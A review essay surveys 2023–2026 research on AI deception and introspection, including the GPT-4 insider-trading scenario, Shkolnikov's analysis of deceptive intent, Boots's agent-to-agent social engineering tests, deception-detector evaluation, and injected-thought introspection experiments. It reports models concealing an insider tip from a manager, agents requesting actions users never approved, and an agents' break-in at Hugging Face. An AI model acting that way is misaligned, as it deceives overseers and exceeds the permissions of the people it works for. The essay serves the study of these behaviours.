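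*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that accounts active in irregular bursts can be automated. Of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of the 40-day study, 99 were irregular by a similar measure, yet they were plainly automated, with median gaps of under four minutes. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These figures include comments, which Li left out, so they don't directly contradict Li's results. The paper also describes a cycle of 30 minutes instead of four hours, and reports six changes to Moltbook's instructions for agents during the study. A change of schedule could make a fully automatic account look irregular. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a study of six AI agents that browse the web, reports that an agent's timing may also change with its task.

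Li also traced six popular themes to their first appearance and found that none began with a clearly regular account. But Li could classify only four of the first posters, and regular accounts made up just 15.3% of all classified accounts, so four chosen at random would include no regular one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The first account to post against humanity fell in the ambiguous range. Li attributed that theme to people mainly because its share of posts fell sevenfold after the site shut down and reopened, but a theme can also fade because everyone gets tired of it.

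The shutdown is Li's main test of the method. A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January, and the site returned on 3 February. Li calls this a 44-hour interruption, but the times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. The site cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that agents run by people came back first.

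Elsewhere the same paper gives the opposite account, in which the regular agents returned first because they needed no manual help. Their share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the first days after it. Both sets of figures could be correct, since one covers six hours and the other several days. But Li treats both as support for the method, and a result can't be strong support if the opposite result would also have counted as support. If every owner had to log in again, the order of return mostly shows how quickly the owners noticed.

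Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin to check the method against, and suggests an experiment in which researchers know which agents people have prompted. A problem would remain even then, because a person can tell an agent what to write and let it post on schedule. Moltbook itself did something similar by suggesting in its instruction file that agents share something they had helped "your human" with, and the phrase "my human" became one of the six themes.

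Timing was better evidence of coordination. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial data, almost all of them on a single day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Unrelated accounts would hardly ever comment so close together across 877 posts, so a shared operator is a much better explanation, although the timing doesn't identify that operator.

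Other researchers claim less about who was posting. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) says that its authors did not check whether all the accounts were non-human. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that some content may come from people imitating agents and that one person may control several accounts.

### Can readers recognise AI text?

Readers do not always recognise AI writing. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) asked 99 students at a Polish university to read a dialogue about exercise and mental health. OpenAI's GPT-4 had written every dialogue. When asked who had created it, 61.6% of the students said that the conversation involved an AI, 28.3% thought it was between two people, and 10.1% were unsure.

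These figures don't show how well the students could tell AI writing from human writing, because no student read a dialogue written by people. A student who always answered "AI" would have scored 100%. If students would also say "AI" about 30% of human dialogues, that answer is about twice as likely for an AI dialogue as for a human one, but if the rate is 60%, the answer is almost no evidence of who wrote the dialogue. Each dialogue also depicted a user getting advice from an AI assistant, so some students may have been describing the scene rather than identifying the author.

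Recognising the AI made no measurable difference to whether students believed the advice. On a scale from 1 to 7, students who recognised the AI rated the dialogue's credibility at 4.11 on average, and those who thought people had written the dialogue rated it at 4.18. The content mattered much more, as the accurate dialogue averaged 5.30 and the most pseudoscientific one averaged 3.36.

### Proving identity and having permission

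Knowing for certain who sent a request doesn't show that the sender has the authority to make it. Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, gives the example of an organisation that asks its AI agent to draft a document. A second agent offers to check the facts and then tells the first to publish. The second agent may be who it claims to be, and its facts may be correct, but the organisation approved only a draft. A shared secret, such as a wartime radio operator's security check, could confirm the second agent's identity but not its authority to order publication.

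Boots tested this in simulated tasks where every agent's identity was genuine. In one set of 60 runs, the second agent reminded the first that it had already agreed to help with the work. In 96.7% of those runs, the first agent then requested an action the user had not approved, compared with 43.3% of matching runs without the reminder. The earlier agreement was real, but it covered only preparing and checking the document.

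In another set, the first agent overstepped its evidence or permissions in 47.5% of runs when it knew only who had sent each message. Showing it where the information in the reports came from raised this to 76.25%. Boots doesn't establish why, but the agent may have treated a well-documented report as a reason to act. Telling it to check both the evidence and the limits of its permission, and giving it trusted results from the evidence checks, reduced the figure to 15%.

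These percentages come from one small model, Qwen3-4B, working on two fictional tasks, and larger models may behave differently. In every run of this second set, Boots relied on separate software, not the model's judgment, to prevent publication. The software compared the requested action with the user's actual permissions and could block it, no matter who had asked.

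## Whether an AI system that misleads means to deceive

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, act as an investment manager in a simulated stock-trading company. The model was under pressure to improve results and received a confidential tip about a merger. It traded on the tip, then avoided mentioning the tip when it reported the trade to a fictional manager, although nobody had told it to lie. GPT-4 is long out of date, but researchers still use the scenario to study deception.

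Nobody disputes that GPT-4 produced the misleading report. At least four causes could explain why:

- A goal of the model's own, such as keeping the profit.
- The assigned role. The prompt described a trader under pressure, and the model may have continued the story as a novelist would.
- Patterns learned in training. Stories about insider trading are full of people who keep quiet about their sources.
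- Chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the model may have favoured an honest report and produced a dishonest one.

Several of these causes could act together. Any one of them could produce the same report, so the report alone is weak evidence that the model had a goal of its own.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes four mistakes researchers can make when they infer a cause from misleading behaviour. It defines deceit as misrepresenting what the system knows, intending both to mislead someone and to achieve an objective. Shkolnikov tested his distinctions on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so others need to confirm its numbers.

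### A secret number that nobody has chosen

Suppose a user asks a model to secretly choose a number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". A few questions later, the user asks for the number and the model answers 7. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice already existed. The user could easily make this mistake here by assuming that the model had 7 in mind all along.

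The state of a standard language model depends only on the text it has processed. If 100 games contain exactly the same text up to the final question, the model is in the same state in all 100. If it then answers 7 in some games and 3 in others, the difference arose when it produced the answer, and it can't have settled on different numbers beforehand.

In his experiment, the models saw ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly. Their later answers were spread across all ten. When he wrote a particular secret choice into the prompt, the models gave it about 99.9% of the answer probability. When he let a model pick an option and left that pick in the text, its later answers matched that option about 99% of the time. The models could therefore stick to a secret choice, but only once it was in the text.

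Another team had asked models for their secret choice at several points in a game and interpreted the changing answers as changing beliefs. Shkolnikov got similar changes when there was no secret choice, and almost none when there was one. The models' explanations were also weak evidence, because when asked why they had chosen an option, they justified whichever one they had already picked. GPT-4's later explanation of its trading report could likewise be a justification of what it had already written.

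The argument applies less well to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. If such a model wrote down a number in its reasoning, it really would have chosen that number.

### Coin flips and preferences

Shkolnikov also imagines a machine that flips two coins. One determines whether it announces "I will trade on insider information" or "I will not", and the other whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine announces that it will trade and will not admit it. Nothing in the machine selects the false report in order to mislead anyone, though the combination looks deceitful. Weighting the coins would make this combination more common without giving the machine any intentions.

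A language model's output includes a similar random step. The model scores every possible next token, and software then picks one, often at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be picked. The scores show what the model prefers, but the chosen token may be one it scored lower. Selection misattribution is the mistake of treating a false output as the model's preference when a true one scored higher.

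To measure the two separately, Shkolnikov gave the models a 20-line equipment log and asked questions such as whether it recorded more than five warnings. The sampling settings made a false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, so roughly 5% of all Gemma's answers and 1% of Qwen's would be false. He also had an external random selector choose between "yes" and "no", and it gave the false answer about 53% of the time. Because the choice was random, the result was bound to be close to half, so it illustrates the argument but adds little evidence.

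Chance is the easiest of the four causes to rule out, because researchers can repeat the test. If a model reported honestly 80% of the time, the chance of it concealing the tip ten times in a row would be about one in 10 million, so a model that repeatedly conceals the tip must be favouring concealment.

A better objection to the GPT-4 experiment, from Shkolnikov, is that early random choices become part of the text the model continues. GPT-4 might have made the trade by chance, and concealing it might then have been the natural continuation. This could explain how the situation arose, but a person who lies to cover up an accident still means to deceive.

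### Does it matter whether the manager already knows?

A model can prefer a false answer for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone. For example, it may have miscounted the warnings in the log. Shkolnikov uses the term "utility misattribution" for treating such a preference as deceit without showing that the benefit of misleading someone contributed to it. One check is to compare a model that made the trade with one that didn't. Inaccuracy could produce false answers from both, whereas a model protecting its profits should deny a trade it made but have no reason to report one it didn't make.

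His most informative experiment varied what the manager, Amy, knew. In one version of the prompt she had no information about the trade beyond the model's report. In the other she already knew about the tip. The report had no effect on the profits in either version. If the models concealed the tip in order to mislead Amy, they should have favoured concealment more when she didn't know, and they did. The table gives the increase in percentage points:

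| Wording of the question | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Positive ("Did non-public information reach you…?") | 59 | 25 |
| Negative ("Was the merger unknown to you…?") | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 33 | 13 |

Concealing the tip means answering "no" to the positive question and "yes" to the negative one. If Amy's ignorance also made the models more likely to say "no" to any question, that would raise the figures in the first row and lower those in the second. Averaging the rows roughly cancels this tendency, which suggests the effect is real. However, Qwen's preference hardly changed when the question was negative.

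The models may instead have become more truthful because the prompt repeated the true answer to the question. To tell them that Amy knew, Shkolnikov wrote that she "knows the merger was communicated to you before it was public". He ran a follow-up that described Amy's records in different words, but the first run failed its checks and the second was inconclusive.

He also told the models to maximise returns. With positive questions, this raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when hiding the tip preserved the profits and by 3 points when hiding it forfeited them. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4 points. As Shkolnikov points out, a trader pursuing profit should have become more honest once concealment cost money. But the effect fell by more than half in both models, which could mean that profit had some influence. Neither interpretation is secure, because the models did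 not reliably pass checks that they understood the payoffs.

### Where the strategy came from

The remaining mistake is emergence misattribution, assuming that a model invented a deceptive strategy because it used one in a new situation. Someone who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener, but whoever wrote the script devised the strategy. In the GPT-4 experiment, the prompt supplied the role, the pressure and the opportunity. Instructions that discouraged insider trading also changed how often the model did it. Shkolnikov takes this as further evidence that the role was responsible, although a trader with selfish goals might also respond to a warning.

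He compared three prompts. The first gave only the role, the second added the aim of preserving the profits and a reason to hide the tip, and the third added an instruction to present the trade as the result of public analysis. That instruction raised the preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen, compared with the second prompt. When the models reasoned in writing first, and he cut the reasoning off before it revealed the answer, the gaps were 36 and 29 points. This was his only main experiment without a preregistered plan. It is unsurprising that models conceal more when told how to, and he accepts that the result doesn't show that they can't devise the tactic themselves.

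In another exploratory comparison, he told the models that the trader was fictional and that they would receive a separate score for their own performance. The score changed Gemma's answers by 6 points and Qwen's by 11, compared with 1 and 3 points for the trader's profits. Playing a role may therefore not be the whole explanation, but the prompt supplied the score as an objective too.

Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows a deceptive objective belonging to the model itself. He says the agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't show one either, because their task prompt supplied the objective. It is hard to see how a language model could meet this standard, since everything it does can be traced to its training, its input or chance. Whether the objective is the model's own is also a separate question from whether the model meant to deceive. An employee who lies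 on the boss's orders means to deceive, and Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside. The experiment on Amy's knowledge is more relevant to intent, despite its flaws.

### Why deception detectors lack reliable test cases

A deception detector is a method for recognising when an AI system intends to deceive, such as a classifier that reads the model's internal activity. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers can't yet tell whether such a detector works. Testing one requires examples known to be deceptive and others known to be honest, and Smith and colleagues think the available examples are too ambiguous.

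Deception comes in degrees, which is part of the difficulty. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may merely have learned that whining opens the door, or it may be trying to influence its owner's beliefs. In the first case it will probably keep whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, while in the second it should give up or try something else. Shkolnikov's test with Amy relies on the same idea.

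Role-play makes deception even harder to label. In one scenario from a published honesty test, the model plays an agent guarding secret documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with a scene describing its own rigid posture and steady voice. It apparently treated the request as fiction, in which case it wasn't trying to fool anyone. When asked who would write such a prompt, it often named AI safety researchers, although the question itself may have made it suspicious. Smith and colleagues have the same doubt about the insider-trading scenario.

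A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to make the model admit otherwise. They did not have this difficulty when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, its false answers about its identity were not lies.

Some answers that look like lies come with an admission that they are wrong. In a draft version of another test, a user says that the right answer to a multiple-choice question about viruses will help him build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting his plan. A system that admits this is probably not trying very hard to deceive the user.

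These cases reflect a general difficulty. We can often infer what an agent believes, wants or does if we know the other two. For example, we know that animals want to eat, so we can guess what an animal believes about a piece of food from what it does. However, researchers don't know what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and its apparent beliefs change with the prompt. In a conversation its only actions are words, so researchers can't catch it saying one thing and doing another.

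Smith and colleagues considered using models' written reasoning to label the examples, since current models usually spell out complicated deceptive plans. But a detector tested only on those examples may only recognise written plans, which future models might not produce. Similarly, if researchers label examples of role-play as deceptive, a detector that recognises only role-play could get a perfect score on them and still miss every real deception. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents that use tools, because an agent's actions may contradict what it says.

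### When a behavioural definition is enough

In a 2024 survey, Peter Park and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining AI deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. Their definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. An investment firm whose software hides illegal trades is in trouble whichever of the four causes is responsible, and old poker programs won people's money without anyone settling whether they meant to bluff. Shkolnikov accepts that the definition is useful for classifying risks. Smith and colleagues also suggest that purely behavioural tests, such as checking whether a model acts differently when it is more obviously being tested, might be more productive in practice.

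Such tests are enough when they resemble the conditions in which people will use the system. Developers can measure how often a chatbot flatters people and train it to do so less, without deciding what it intends. Predicting what a system will do in new conditions is harder, because each of the four causes would lead to different behaviour. If the assigned role produced the concealment, a different prompt might stop it, and if chance did, a stricter rule for picking words would help. But if the model had a goal of its own, it could be honest in every test and conceal information only when it expected nobody to check. A behavioural definition is therefore adequate for judging harm already observed, but passing tests based on it doesn't justify much confidence that a system is safe.

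### Planting a thought and asking about it

If a model is asked whether it meant to mislead, checking its answer requires some independent knowledge of what was happening inside it. The model has learned from human writing how people describe their thoughts, so it could give a convincing account without any access to its own workings.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gets that knowledge by planting an internal state. The paper first appeared online in October 2025 and covers experiments on Claude models at Anthropic. The main one works like this:

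1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Subtract the average for many other words, which leaves a pattern associated with bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network, and that they will do so in some trials.
3. Add the bread pattern to its activations in some trials and leave them alone in others.
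4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

To succeed, the model had to report an injection before mentioning the word, identify the concept and give a coherent answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time with the most favourable settings. Without an injection, the publicly released models made no false reports in 100 trials.

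Even with no false reports in 100 trials, the rate of false reports could plausibly be as high as 3%. A report of an injection is therefore at least about seven times as likely with an injection as without one. A denial is much less informative, because Opus 4.1 failed on about 80% of the injected trials. If every failure were a denial, a denial would lower the odds of an injection by only about a fifth.

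The injections might have made the model say "yes" to everything, so Lindsey tried them with unrelated questions whose answer was "no". Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often. But the explanation in step 2 seems to matter. When the researchers left it out and asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, "yes" answers rose from 20% to 42% with an injection, but only two of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the planted concept.

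In another experiment, about intentions, the researchers typed the word "bread" as the start of Opus 4.1's reply to something unrelated. When they asked about it afterwards, the model called the word an accident. If they also injected the bread pattern into the activations from before the reply, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. Lindsey infers that the model was consulting its earlier state to decide whether it had meant to say the word. That may be so, but the intention it claimed had not produced the word, because the researchers had typed it.

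### Attempts to repeat the result in 2026

Other models can also detect injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, tested Google's Gemma 3 27B. Before it was trained to be an assistant, the model reported injections about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. The finished model made no false reports, but it detected only 10.8% of weak injections. When the researchers disabled the part of its internal activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false reports rose to 7.3%. Learning to refuse had apparently taught the model to deny having thoughts, so a denial may reflect its training more than its internal state.

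In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best point in the network, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%. Neither reported an injection when there was none, though there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models were much worse at naming the concept, which they got right at most about 14% of the time. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" in 74.8% of cases. The models apparently detected that something was unusual and then guessed what it was.

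Qwen's answers to their control questions are another reason for caution. At many points in the network, injecting a thought made Qwen as likely to say that another model had an injected thought as to say that it had one itself. Even with settings that passed this check, in 29% of trials it claimed to feel as though it had hands. It said "yes" somewhat more often when asked about its own injected thoughts than when asked absurd questions like the one about hands, and Lederman and Mahowald rely on that difference.

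For smaller models, a general bias towards "yes" may fully explain the results. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections moved answers towards "yes" just as much when models were asked whether the Moon is made of green cheese. It notes that larger models may not have this problem. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) avoids yes-or-no questions by asking which of ten positions in the text received an injection. Three small models did better than the 10% expected from guessing, which a bias towards "yes" can't explain.

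What a model reads beforehand can greatly affect whether it detects an injection. *Latent Introspection* (2026) removed the injection before asking the model about it, so the model could rely only on traces left in its stored record of the conversation. Normally the injection had almost no effect on the model's answers. After the model had read a document explaining how it might detect such traces, it identified 39.9% of injections, with false reports in 0.8% of trials.

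*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tests whether the models detect the injection itself or only that something is unusual. In the original design, every trial with an injection is also unusual, so noticing either would produce the same answers. The researchers added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Like showing a facilitator and her client different pictures, this separates two explanations that otherwise fit the results equally well. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had seemed to detect injections, often reported an injection in these trials too.

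That mistake is understandable if the only choices are "injected" and "normal", since an odd prompt also changes a model's internal state. But the two models still couldn't tell the cases apart when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, which is a more damaging result. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original test can't establish introspection, though they don't claim that models lack it. They couldn't run their version on Lindsey's Claude models because people outside Anthropic have no access to the activations.

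### What a planted thought can prove

Planting a state in a model can prove that the state affects what the model reports. The trials differ only in the injection, so if the model reports a thought about bread more often after a bread injection, the injection must be responsible. This is better evidence than any conversation could provide, because it shows that the model's account of itself changes with its internal state.

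Singh and colleagues object that an internal change can affect a system's report without the system observing itself. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number got too high. They are right that this would not be introspection in a demanding sense. An investigator might still find such reports useful, just as a thermometer is useful without understanding heat. But the investigator needs to know whether the reports are accurate about the states that matter, and the injection experiments cover very few of those states.

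Astronomers at Parkes produced perytons by opening a microwave oven door, but this did not prove that an oven had caused every peryton. Similarly, injecting a word can cause a model to report it correctly, but this doesn't show that the model will report correctly whenever a state arises naturally. An aim to mislead a manager may look nothing like the pattern for "bread", and nobody knows how to record such an aim in GPT-4 and compare it with the model's explanation. Even a successful report can mix accurate and invented details. Lindsey could verify that Opus 4.1 had detected an injection and named the concept, but could not verify its descriptions of how the thought felt.

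The models in these experiments also had no obvious reason to hide an injected word, whereas a model that meant to deceive would have a reason to hide its intent. A denial would be little evidence of innocence, because a model that meant to deceive and one that misled someone by mistake would both deny bad intent.

An admission can be more useful. Smith and colleagues note that models trained to lie will often confess when asked whether they just lied, which suggests that their lying was not very strategic. Researchers can train a model to resist confessing, but then they can no longer confirm by asking that it has the belief they intended. They can instead plant a belief that affects the model's behaviour. For example, models trained to believe that the user is a particular gender, and not to reveal this, are still influenced by the belief in how they act. To test self-reports about deception,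 researchers could train a model to conceal something, confirm from its actions that it has this aim, and then ask about the aim when an honest answer would defeat it.
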